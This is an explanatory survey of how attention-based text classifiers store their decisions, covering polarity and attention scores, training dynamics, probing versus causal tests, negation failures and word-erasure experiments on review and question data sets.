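# Robustness of attention-based text classifiers and where their decisions are encoded

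## How these classifiers work and what it means for a decision to be stored in one part

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", label an online comment "toxic" or "acceptable", or assign a diagnosis code to a hospital discharge summary. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and many contain an attention mechanism, a layer that gives each word a weight when it combines the words into a single vector. Even accurate classifiers can change their decisions after small edits to the text. A decision flip is a change in the label that the classifier ranks first. Brittleness is the tendency to flip after a small edit that should not alter the label, such as replacing one word with a near-synonym.

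How brittle a classifier is may depend on which part of the network determines the label. In some classifiers, the vector for a single word such as "superb" already favours one label, and the rest of the network does little more than add up the word vectors. In others, later layers compute the label from combinations of words. It is hard to tell which kind a classifier is, because "stored" can mean several things and the usual tests of brittleness do not all measure the same thing.

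### One review, step by step

A classifier might have to label the review "dull plot, superb acting" as either positive or negative. The notation here is close to that of *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020).

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table of learned vectors. The vector for the token at position j is its word embedding, e_j, and it is the same in every text where the token occurs. An encoder, if there is one, then turns the embeddings into a second set of vectors, h_j, called contextualised representations. The encoder mixes information between positions, so the vector at "dull" may also contain information about "superb".

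The attention layer has to reduce all the h_j to one vector. In the common additive form it does so in two steps:

a_j = V · tanh(M h_j + b)

α_j = exp(a_j) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

The matrix M and the vector b transform h_j into a form suited to scoring, and tanh squashes each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1. The context vector V acts as a fixed template. Its dot product with the squashed vector is the attention score a_j, which is high when the position resembles what V has been trained to match. The second line, the softmax, makes every score positive and divides by the total, so that the attention weights α_j sum to 1. M, b and V are all learned in training. A simpler variant, scaled dot-product attention, skips the tanh step and sets a_j = V · h_j / λ, where the constant λ keeps the scores moderate.

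The classifier then forms the weighted average h = Σ α_j h_j and takes its dot product with a vector of output weights W. The result is the output score s. A positive s gives the label "positive", a negative s the label "negative". (With more than two labels there is one score per label and the highest wins.)

Sun and Lu rewrite the last step in a way that makes the question of location easier to pose. Since s = h · W, it also equals Σ α_j s_j, where s_j = h_j · W is the polarity score of the token at position j: how far that one vector pushes the output towards a label. Suppose there is no encoder, so that h_j = e_j, and suppose training has produced these (invented) values:

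| Token | Polarity score s_j | Attention score a_j | Attention weight α_j | Contribution α_j s_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −3 | 2 | 0.44 | −1.32 |
| plot | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| superb | +4 | 2 | 0.44 | +1.76 |
| acting | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

The contributions add up to +0.44, and the review comes out as positive, though not by much.

### From no encoder to many layers

The table describes the simplest classifiers, which have no encoder. Some versions pass each embedding separately through a small network before attention, but no information passes between positions, so word order has no effect. "Superb plot, dull acting" gets the same score as "dull plot, superb acting". These classifiers can still be nearly as accurate as those that use word order. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and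 Aletras (2021) trained attention classifiers with five kinds of encoder. On long film reviews, the version that processes each position separately scored 0.88 on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect, against 0.89 for a recurrent encoder. Accuracy alone therefore reveals little about where a classifier stores its decision. In removal tests, however, the predictions of models without an encoder change more easily.

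A second family puts a recurrent or convolutional encoder under a single attention layer. A recurrent encoder such as a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) processes the text in both directions and carries a running state, so each h_j can contain information from the entire text. A convolutional encoder combines only neighbouring words. The one that Serrano and Smith (2019) tested in *Is Attention Interpretable?* covers at most two words on either side. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, applied attention twice, first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document. The one-layer design is old for the field but still in use. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) uses it and recommends the attention layer partly because it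 "improves interpretability during analysis".

Transformers replace the single attention layer with a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads that run in parallel. In each head, every position computes its own set of weights over other positions, so one head produces a table of word-to-word weights, whereas the older design produces one weight per word. The version of GPT-2 that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) examines has 144 heads. Between the attention steps, small networks transform the vector at each position. By the last layer, the vector at "dull" has been mixed with information from other positions many times, so no single α_j measures how much the word "dull" affected the decision.

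Developers rarely train a transformer classifier from scratch. They usually fine-tune a model such as BERT, which has already learned to predict missing words from a large amount of unlabelled text. They add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples, usually adjusting all the weights a little. Fine-tuning clearly helped in the comparison by Chrysostomou and Aletras, where BERT scored about 0.90 on single-sentence reviews and the recurrent and position-by-position encoders scored about 0.76. A fine-tuned classifier also contains a great deal that it learned for predicting words rather than for classification.

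### Changing the text, the vectors or the weights

Suppose we replace "superb" in the four-word review with "splendid", a word that was rare in the training data and ended up with a polarity score of only +1 and an attention score of 1. The output drops from +0.44 to −1.6, and the label flips. The new word pushes the output less towards "positive", and its lower attention score also raises the weight on "dull" from 0.44 to 0.61.

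Someone with access to the model's internals can instead leave the text unchanged and shift a tenth of the attention weight from "superb" to "dull". This also flips the label, with a score of −0.26. They can also alter an internal representation, for example by subtracting a small multiple of W from the averaged vector h. A large enough multiple flips any decision on any text, even if no reasonable edit to the text would change its label, because the altered vector may not be one that any real review would produce.

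With an encoder, the effects of changing the attention weights and changing the words differ even more. Suppose a BiLSTM has spread the overall verdict across the sentence, so that all four positions have polarity scores between +0.3 and +0.5. The output is a weighted average of those scores, so no choice of attention weights can make it negative. But replacing "superb" makes the encoder recompute all four vectors, and their scores may all turn negative. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found many real cases in which very different weights gave nearly the same output, which set off a long dispute about whether attention explains anything. This finding doesn't show that the same classifiers withstand edits to the text.

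Removing a word can mean two operations that are easy to confuse. Erasure here means setting the word's attention weight to zero and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, as Serrano and Smith do. Chrysostomou and Aletras instead delete the token from the text. Both methods give exactly the same output without an encoder, because the other words' vectors never depended on the removed word. If the model has an encoder, the outputs differ because the remaining vectors still contain information from the erased word.

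Either way, the result may be unlike anything in the training data. Serrano and Smith rescale the weights to keep the averaged vector from becoming smaller than any the output layer received in training. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that when words are deleted, a drop in the predicted probability may come from the oddness of the damaged text rather than the loss of an important word.

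### Readable, used, sufficient

Saying that a decision is stored in one part of a classifier can mean that someone could predict the label from that part's internal vectors. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on those vectors to predict a property such as sentiment. The probe needs to be simple for its success to mean much. The embeddings and their order together determine everything a classifier computes, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the label from any classifier's embeddings by reproducing the computation of the later layers.

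A stronger claim is that the model uses the information in that part. Researchers test this by removing or changing the information and watching the output. If the output changes, the part matters. If it doesn't, the question stays open because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

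The strongest claim is that the part alone determines the label. The usual test is activation patching, in which researchers copy the part's values from a run on a positive text into a run on a negative one and check whether the label becomes positive regardless of the rest of the text. In the invented example, the embedding of "superb" passes the test of use, since erasing it turns the review negative. But it does not determine the label by itself. If "wooden" is as negative as "dull", the output for "dull plot, wooden dialogue, superb acting" is −0.59.

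A probe can recover information from a classifier even when that information is useless for the classifier's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained classifiers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of classifiers only on the roughly 70,000 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help to tell the labels apart. Probes on the resulting sentence vectors still distinguished past from present 78 to 83 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Probes on classifiers trained with mixed tenses did hardly better, at 80 to 83 per cent. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In a model that simply sums its word embeddings, probe accuracy fell from 84 to 60 per cent when the embeddings started as random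 vectors instead. Some present-tense sentences probably got into the past-tense set, because the automatic parser used to sort sentences by tense agreed with the benchmark's own labels only 89 per cent of the time, but hardly enough to explain why the two sets of results are so close.

That experiment depends on how the training data was designed. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead changed BERT's vectors directly and measured the effect on its ability to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the component along the probe's direction from each vector, and repeated this until no new probe could do better than guessing. One property was whether a word began a phrase, which a probe could identify 85 per cent of the time before removal, against 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Removing it left word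 prediction accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2 per cent compared with 94.0 before, but removing broad parts of speech cut accuracy to 62 per cent.

The removal method can exaggerate how much a model relies on a property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran part of the study in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of three properties, they found that deleting the same number of random directions did even more harm, so the original drops are weak evidence that the model used those properties. This hardly affects the result on phrase beginnings, because removing that information had no effect. But Elazar and colleagues removed it at the end of the network, so an earlier layer may have used the phrase boundaries and left a readable trace of them.

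The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses persists in larger, more recent models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, and split the model's internal vectors into thousands of features. Of the 100 features that weighed most in the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Switching off features on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, against 6 per cent for features only on the probe's list and 1 per cent for random ones. Over five resamplings the difference was smaller, at 10.5 per cent for features on both lists and 5.9 per cent for those only on the probe's list, so the latter also had some effect on the answer. Conversely, in a study of image models that count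 objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports middle-layer vectors from which probes recovered little about the count, although patching them changed the answer.

### Highlighted words as reasons

Many people encounter attention weights through a tool that shades the words with the largest weights, and they take the shading as the reason for the label. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of such explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not show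 how the model reached those answers. Conversely, a faithful explanation of a bad decision may look absurd, but a developer needs to see it.

The worst case they describe is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. Medical records raise a similar worry. Jain and Wallace tested attention on texts that included discharge summaries, averaging nearly 1,900 words, which a classifier had to sort by whether they carried the code for diabetes. A clerk who sees "insulin" shaded in such a document has good reason to stop reading there, even if the classifier based its decision on other words.

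Whether the shading can be trusted depends on where the information about the label is stored. If each position's vector holds little beyond its own word, a large weight on "insulin" at least concerns "insulin". After an encoder has mixed the text, that vector may hold information from an earlier sentence, so the shaded word shows where the information is stored but not necessarily where it came from. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and they call for measuring how faithful a method is for each model, task and kind of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with different measures giving different results across tasks and models.

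## Classifiers without an encoder, where the word embeddings carry the label

Without an encoder, each word has one polarity score and one attention score, which are the same in every text. A label is therefore easiest to trace to its source in this kind of classifier, which Sun and Lu used to track both scores through training.

### The output as an average of word scores

Without an encoder, the polarity score s_j in the weighted average s = Σ α_j s_j is e_j · W. All words share the output weights W, so "moving" can count as positive and "drags" as negative only if their embeddings differ. Serrano and Smith also say that the embeddings in such a model must directly encode the decision.

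A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged, so the attention weights can affect the label only when a text contains both positive and negative words.

Writing out the softmax gives a stricter result:

s = Σ exp(a_j) s_j / Σ exp(a_j)

The denominator is always positive, so the label depends only on the numerator. Each word adds a fixed amount to the numerator, exp(a_j) s_j, whatever the other words are. The classifier therefore gives the same labels as one that stores a signed number for each word and adds them up. Adding a constant to the output doesn't change this, because it is equivalent to shifting every polarity score equally. Attention still affects how training arrives at those numbers and how large the output score is.

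### How words acquire their scores in training

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Sun and Lu work out how these adjustments change the two scores. They use scaled dot-product attention, a_j = V · e_j / λ, and an idealised, balanced data set with three kinds of word. Positive and negative words are frequent but occur only in texts with the same label, while neutral words are equally common in positive and negative texts.

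Apart from a constant factor, the polarity score of a word e changes at the rate

(V · W / λ) ρ(e) + |W|² π(e) + Σ y β α_j (e · e_j)

where π(e) = Σ y β α and ρ(e) = Σ y β α (s_e − s).

Here y is a text's true label, +1 or −1, and β is the probability the model still assigns to the wrong label. The sums in π and ρ run over the occurrences of e, and the last sum in the rate runs over every word position in the training data.

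The term with π(e) gives the basic separation of words by sentiment. When a word occurs in a positive text, the gradient step moves its embedding slightly along W, which raises its dot product with W. An occurrence in a negative text moves the embedding the other way. Over many steps, the dot product rises for positive words and falls for negative ones, while for neutral words the moves roughly cancel.

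The last term comes from changes in W. Training turns W towards the averaged vectors of positive texts and away from those of negative texts, so a word also gains positive polarity if its embedding resembles those of other positive words. The term with ρ(e) is a disturbance because ρ(e) is positive for both positive and negative words, which pushes both groups in the same direction. A reasonably large λ keeps this term small.

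The attention score changes, up to the same constant factor, at the rate

(1/λ²) [ λ (V · W) π(e) + |V|² ρ(e) + Σ y β α_j (e · e_j)(s_j − s) ]

In this formula, ρ(e) is helpful because a positive word in a positive text has a higher polarity score than the whole text, so giving it more weight moves the output toward the correct label. The same reasoning applies to a negative word in a negative text. Both kinds of word gain attention, while neutral words gain little. Once training is under way, the last term tends to work in the same direction.

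The term with π(e) can disrupt the pattern. If V · W is positive, the term raises the attention scores of positive words and lowers those of negative words, and if V · W is negative, it does the reverse. This happens because both scores are computed from the same embedding. When V and W point partly the same way, moving an embedding along W to change its polarity also changes its attention score. The π(e) term is the only one in the brackets with a factor of λ, so it dominates when λ is large. The attention score then reflects which label a word favours instead of how much the word matters. Polarity scores don't have this problem, because a large λ only shrinks the disturbance to them.

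### Accurate classifiers with uninformative attention

Sun and Lu checked the analysis on four data sets: single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, averaging 18 words), full film reviews from IMDB (183 words), newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, and posts about motorcycles, medicine or guns. All embeddings started from random values, so nothing learned elsewhere could help. The model without an encoder reached these test accuracies, in per cent:

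| λ | SST | IMDB | Hockey or baseball | Three newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| 20 | 81.4 | 89.6 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| 50 | 80.8 | 89.8 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 94.5 |

At λ = 10, the scores matched the analysis's predictions. Positive and negative words had polarity scores of opposite sign, and both generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. A word's attention weight also depends on the other words in the text, so a word with a low attention score can still get a large weight. In the text "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, and "progress" got a large weight only because its score was the least negative.

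At λ = 100 on SST, positive words had lower attention scores than neutral ones, so someone who read the scores as importance would conclude that neutral words mattered more. Yet accuracy was 81.2 per cent, against 82.2 per cent at λ = 10. That difference is about 18 sentences in a test set of 1,821, which is small enough to be chance, especially since the table gives results for only one random start per setting.

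The polarity scores explain this. At λ = 100 their range was roughly twice what it was at λ = 10, while the attention scores all lay between about −0.05 and 0.1. With attention scores that close together, no word can get more than about 1.2 times the weight of another. The classifier was almost taking a plain average of the polarity scores, so the label depended almost entirely on the embeddings. Sun and Lu also tried adding a penalty that kept V · W small. This restored sensible attention scores at large λ but did not significantly improve accuracy.

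Setting λ to 0.001 reduced accuracy to near chance on every data set. Dividing by 0.001 multiplies the scores by a thousand, so the softmax tends to give almost all the weight to one word. With a recurrent encoder under the attention layer, the same setting still gave 79.8 per cent accuracy on SST and 87.7 per cent on IMDB, probably because a single position after an encoder can hold information about the whole text, whereas a word embedding holds information only about its word.

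Near-equal weights may do more harm on other kinds of text. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study artificial sequences in which positive examples contain a faint signal at a few random positions and negative examples are pure noise. Averaging all positions dilutes the signal, so the strength a classifier needs grows with √L, where L is the sequence length. If the text is a hundred times longer, the signal must be ten times stronger. For an attention classifier, the required strength grows only with log L. Film reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so averaging does well on them, but a long hospital record that mentions diabetes once is closer to the artificial sequences.

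### What one training step does to an embedding

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, prove that the sorting of words by label begins with the very first step of training. Their model has the same form as Sun and Lu's. V is the embedding of an extra classification token added to each text, and W stays fixed in the analysis. They define the signed frequency f of a word as its number of occurrences in positive texts minus its number in negative texts, divided by the total number of tokens in the training data. After one gradient step of size η,

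e_new = e_old + (η/2) f W + error

With high probability, the error has length at most 11 η d^(−1/4), where d is the embedding dimension (at least 256, and larger for any vocabulary of realistic size). V changes only by an error of the same size.

At the start of training, all attention scores are close to zero, so every position gets nearly the same weight, and the model assigns nearly equal probability to both labels for every text. Each occurrence of a word in a positive text therefore moves its embedding by the same small amount along W, and each occurrence in a negative text moves it back by that amount. The embedding's net movement is thus proportional to the number of times the word occurs in positive texts minus the number of times it occurs in negative texts.

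Suppose the training data contain 1,000 reviews of 200 words each. A word that occurs 120 times in positive reviews and 20 times in negative ones has a signed frequency of 100/200,000. A word that occurs six times, always in positive reviews, has a signed frequency of 6/200,000. The first step moves the common word about 17 times as far, even though the rare word is the more reliable sign of a good review.

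Wu and colleagues use 2,048 dimensions in their experiments. At that size, the lemma's error bound is about 1.6η, which exceeds the largest possible signal, 0.5η, from a word that makes up the entire training set. The proof therefore establishes the direction in which embeddings move only when they are very wide, and the evidence for ordinary widths is experimental.

A further theorem concerns attention. It assumes that each training text contains exactly one relevant word, which occurs only under that text's label, and that every other word has a signed frequency of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues freeze the embeddings after the first step and train only V, using gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. V then grows without bound. If its direction settles, the limiting direction gives the relevant word the top attention score in every text, possibly tied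 with other words. It is also the max-margin direction for the words it selects. That means it points along the shortest vector p for which

p · (e − e′) ≥ 1

holds for every selected word e and every unselected word e′ in the same text. As V lengthens, the gaps between attention scores widen until the softmax gives the selected words practically all the weight.

Because of ties, V may also select irrelevant words. Wu and colleagues show that it cannot select every word, and that it selects only the relevant ones if that selection allows a clearly larger margin than any other. Real reviews violate the theorem's assumption because they usually contain several opinion words and few perfectly neutral ones. The required size is also impractical, at more than 10^44 dimensions for two texts of two words each.

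In their experiments, Wu and colleagues dropped these restrictions and trained all the parameters to convergence on 50,000 IMDB reviews and a similar sample of Yelp reviews, counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. They then compared each word's embedding with its label balance, (f₊ − f₋)/(f₊ + f₋), where f₊ and f₋ are the word's counts in positive and negative reviews. The embedding's dot product with W, the polarity score, rose with this balance, and its dot product with V, the attention score, rose with the balance's absolute value. A two-layer model showed much the same pattern, although it reached a loss of about 10⁻⁵, compared with about 10⁻¹ for the one-layer model. The embeddings evidently still carried the label even though the extra layer fitted the data far better.

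Other work also finds that models learn about individual words before context. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, trained sequence-prediction models from very small initial values. The embeddings first matched the statistics linking each token to its label, and later those involving the surrounding tokens. The effects of context start out weak because they depend on products of several embeddings, and products of very small numbers are even smaller. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) reports that recurrent translation models first learn to translate individual words from co-occurrence statistics, and that this knowledge then drives the learning of attention.

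### How a near-synonym flips the label

The short review "plot drags but moving" shows what this way of storing the label means for robustness. Suppose training has produced the following (invented) scores, and an editor replaces "moving" with "touching":

| Word | Attention score | Polarity score | Weight with "moving" | Weight with "touching" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
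| drags | 1 | −2 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| moving | 1.5 | +2 | 0.49 | – |
| touching | 0.5 | +1.5 | – | 0.26 |

The original output is 0.49 × 2 − 0.30 × 2, or +0.38 before rounding the weights. With "touching" it is −0.47, and the label flips from positive to negative. The lower polarity of "touching", which is still clearly positive at +1.5, is not enough to explain the flip, because that change alone would have left the output at +0.14. Lowering only the attention score, to 0.5, would have made the output −0.34. Most of the drop comes from attention weight shifting from "moving" to "drags".

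The fixed amount each word adds to the numerator gives the same answer faster. "Drags" adds −5.44, "moving" +8.96 and "touching" only +2.47. Replacing "moving" with any word that adds less than 5.44 flips this review's label. Replacing it with "touching" also takes 6.49 off the numerator of every other review in which "moving" occurs. Neutral words do not affect the label, because even a hundred more of them would bring the output closer to zero without changing its sign.

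"Touching" might have weaker scores than "moving" if it is rarer in the training data. The training results suggest that a rare synonym gets a weaker label signal because fewer occurrences have shifted its embedding, but neither paper tested this. Sun and Lu counted a word as positive or negative only if it occurred more than five times under its label, and Wu and colleagues removed tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times.

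The closest evidence comes from Lu, Mao and Nayak (2020), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*. Their model also lacks an encoder, though it gives each word a separate learned vector for computing attention. For a word that determines the label, in a text with m other words, they prove that during training the embedding's length and the attention score a stay tied together:

length = √(2 (a + (exp(a) − 1)/m))

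The proof assumes that embeddings and attention scores start near zero. Words with longer embeddings have higher attention scores, and the greater attention weight makes their embeddings grow faster. A word that develops weaker polarity than others is therefore also likely to receive less attention, as "touching" does in the example.

Lu and colleagues followed two words during training on SST. "Best" occurred in 128 training samples, 103 of them positive, while "powerful" occurred in 36, all positive. At first the embedding of "best" grew much faster and drew more attention. Its growth later slowed because it also occurred in negative samples, and "powerful" overtook it. Rarity therefore delays a word that consistently occurs with one label, and how far behind the word remains depends on when training stops. Some words still seem to be behind at the end of training. The most attended words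 across the whole training set were then less consistent than one might expect, which Lu and colleagues attribute partly to strongly indicative words occurring too rarely to be trained enough.

Rare words can also get the wrong polarity by chance. If a word unrelated to sentiment occurs in three reviews from a balanced data set, there is a one in four chance that all three have the same label. A positive word may appear in two negative reviews and one positive one, and so start with negative polarity.

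In the extreme case, a synonym never occurs in training, and its embedding keeps its random starting value. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, built data sets whose training and test texts had similar language but shared none of the key words. Performance dropped sharply across a range of then state-of-the-art classifiers, so models with an encoder also rely on particular words. Separate attack experiments are needed to measure how often an attacker can find a harmful synonym for a given text.

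### What pretrained embeddings would change

Developers often start from embeddings pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text. *Joint Embedding of Words and Labels for Text Classification* (2018) cites several studies in which success at text classification depended largely on the quality of the word embeddings. The best-known sets are word2vec, which learns by predicting words from their neighbours or neighbours from a word, and GloVe, which uses counts of how often words occur together. Both give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "touching" would probably start out near "moving".

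Sun and Lu leave pretrained embeddings to future work, but their formula for the polarity score suggests how they could help. Its last term, Σ y β α_j (e · e_j), covers every word in the training data, including words in texts where e never occurs. If the embedding of "touching" has a large dot product with that of "moving", then each positive review containing "moving" also raises the polarity of "touching". With random embeddings, that dot product starts close to zero, so the polarity of "touching" has to come from its own few occurrences. The last term in the attention formula lets words share attention scores in a similar way.

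This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Under scaled dot-product attention, both scores are dot products with the embedding, so moving the embedding of "touching" halfway to that of "moving" also moves both scores halfway, to 1.0 and +1.75. The output is then −0.09, so the label still flips. At three quarters of the way, the output is +0.13 and the label does not change.

If the developer lets the embeddings change during further training, the vector for "moving" may shift far from its starting point while the vector for "touching" hardly changes, which can reopen the gap between them. Freezing the embeddings prevents this, but vectors based on context may place "good" and "bad" close together because the two words fit into many of the same sentences. The output weights must then separate them using whatever small difference remains.

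### Word order and negation

This kind of classifier ignores word order, even with better embeddings, so it cannot represent which words "not" applies to. It gives "it is not long and it is funny" the same label as "it is long and it is not funny", though only the first recommends the film.

Without an encoder, a classifier that correctly labels "good" positive and both "bad" and "not good" negative must mislabel "not bad". Its output for "not good" is a weighted average of the scores for "not" and "good". Since "good" has a positive score, this average can be negative only if "not" has a negative score. The output for "not bad" is then an average of two negative scores, which is negative whatever the attention weights are.

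In *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, Sun, Li and Lu (2023) observed this failure in trained models. They used a version of SST that also labels shorter phrases, and put "not" in front of positive and negative adjectives. Their self-attention model uses word positions to compute attention weights, but its output is still a weighted sum of word scores. It handled negated positive adjectives, but adding "not" to negative adjectives made the score even more negative. "Not" occurred 2,086 times in negative training examples and 813 times in positive ones, so the model had learned a negative score for it.

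This weakness barely lowers accuracy on ordinary test sets. In Sun and Lu's experiments at λ = 10, adding a recurrent encoder, which can use word order, slightly lowered accuracy, to 81.7 per cent on SST and 87.8 per cent on IMDB. Most reviews evidently contain enough plainly positive or negative words for a word list to get the label right.

To handle "not bad", a model needs some way for one word to change the effect of another. Sun and colleagues also tested a model that multiplies the vectors of neighbouring words instead of adding them, so the first word can reverse the second's contribution. It handled negated negative adjectives much better. Their convolutional model and a Transformer failed in ways similar to the self-attention model, though both mix information between positions.

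## Removing words at the attention layer, with and without an encoder

An encoder copies information from each word into the vectors at other positions, so removing a word's position from the attention layer may not remove the word's influence on the label. To measure this effect, Serrano and Smith trained classifiers that differ in how far the encoder mixes information, erased positions at the attention layer one after another, and recorded when the label changed.

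### The classifiers and the data

Three of the four data sets contain reviews labeled with the reviewer's rating. The fourth, Yahoo Answers, contains questions sorted into ten topics.

| Data set | Labels | Words per text | Sentences per text | Training and validation texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 1,400,000 | 50,000 |
| IMDB | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 122,121 | 13,548 |
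| Amazon | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 3,000,000 | 650,000 |
| Yelp | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 650,000 | 50,000 |

For each data set they trained six models, combining two designs with three encoder options. The hierarchical models follow the two-level design of Yang and colleagues, with a last attention layer over sentences. The flat models have a single attention layer over all the words of the text. Each design has one version with a recurrent encoder (a bidirectional GRU, which is similar to an LSTM but simpler), one with a convolutional encoder that covers two positions on either side, and one with no encoder. They erase only at the last attention layer, so in a hierarchical model they remove whole sentences.

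The models reached these test accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, recurrent | 75.5 | 49.1 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| Flat, convolutional | 73.1 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 60.7 |
| Flat, no encoder | 72.3 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 58.2 |
| Hierarchical, recurrent | 74.6 | 50.3 | 56.9 | 63.0 |
| Hierarchical, convolutional | 72.8 | 48.9 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| Hierarchical, no encoder | 73.1 | 46.1 | 51.2 | 58.6 |

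A flat model with no encoder scores 3.2 points lower on Yahoo and 6.4 points lower on Amazon than one with a recurrent encoder. The drops on IMDB and Yelp fall between these.

### Erasure and the order of removal

When Serrano and Smith erase a set of positions, the rescaled weights on the others are:

α′_j = α_j / Σ_(k not erased) α_k

In the invented review "dull plot, superb acting", erasing "superb" raises the attention weight on "dull" from 0.44 to 0.79, and the output falls from +0.44 to −2.4. The encoder runs only once, on the complete text, so its vectors don't change. Serrano and Smith chose this setup to test the attention layer separately from the layers before it.

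The ideal measurement would be the smallest set of positions whose erasure flips the label. Finding it means trying every subset, and a 73-word review has about 10^22 of them. Serrano and Smith instead erase positions in a fixed order until the label changes, and report the fraction erased by then. They compare four orders:

- random
- by attention weight, largest first
- by gradient, meaning how fast the probability of the winning label rises as the position's attention weight rises
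- by the product of attention weight and gradient

In the two-label classifier of the earlier sections, the gradient for a positive decision is proportional to the polarity score s_j, and its product with the attention weight is proportional to the contribution α_j s_j. The attention order can go wrong because an attention weight has no sign, so a word with a large weight may count against the label. For example, "dull" and "superb" have the same attention weight, but erasing "dull" only makes the review more positive.

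Any of these orders can miss a smaller set of positions whose removal would change the label, so each fraction is an upper limit on the minimum needed. When the label survives until one position is left, Serrano and Smith remove that too and feed the output layer a vector of zeros, which always gets the same label. Texts that kept this label throughout can therefore never flip, and Serrano and Smith leave them out of the analysis. These texts have some of the most persistent labels, so the reported fractions somewhat understate how much can be removed before a label changes.

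### How soon the label flips

Flat recurrent models kept their labels for a remarkably long time, given that they spread attention over dozens or hundreds of words and chose among at least five labels. The fraction of words removed before the label changed had a median or lower quartile at or very near 1 for several combinations of model, data set and removal order, so most of those texts kept their label until almost no words were left. Flat convolutional models changed labels much sooner. The fraction was lower still without an encoder, and even removing words in random order changed labels sooner than it had with one, especially on Amazon. In the flat model without an encoder, between 0.5 and 12.4 per cent of Amazon reviews, depending on the order, still kept their label after more than half their words were removed.

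Serrano and Smith give exact figures for erasing just one position. The table shows the percentage of test texts whose label flipped in flat models.

| Data set | Position erased | Recurrent | Convolutional | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | largest attention weight | 9.3 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Yahoo Answers | largest product | 13.8 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| IMDB | largest attention weight | 14.6 | 17.5 | 27.9 |
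| IMDB | largest product | 18.5 | 27.2 | 36.8 |
| Amazon | largest attention weight | 7.9 | 8.1 | 27.3 |
| Amazon | largest product | 11.4 | 35.4 | 39.7 |
| Yelp | largest attention weight | 8.3 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| Yelp | largest product | 11.0 | 21.7 | 28.6 |

When the position to erase is selected by the product, recurrent models flip least and models without an encoder flip most on all four data sets. Selecting it by attention alone reverses this ranking on Yahoo. On Amazon, selecting by attention makes the convolutional model look as stable as the recurrent one, with a flip rate of 8.1 per cent. But erasing the single position selected by the product flips the convolutional model's decision in 35.4 per cent of reviews, so much of its apparent stability came from erasing the wrong position.

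The other results are consistent with this. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order beat the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost on. Without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

Hierarchical models also change their predictions most often without an encoder. Erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed the label of 39.6 per cent of Amazon reviews without an encoder and 10.3 per cent with a recurrent one. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders is smaller here, probably because the sequences are short. An average Amazon review has 4.3 sentences, so an encoder that reaches two sentences in each direction covers nearly all of it.

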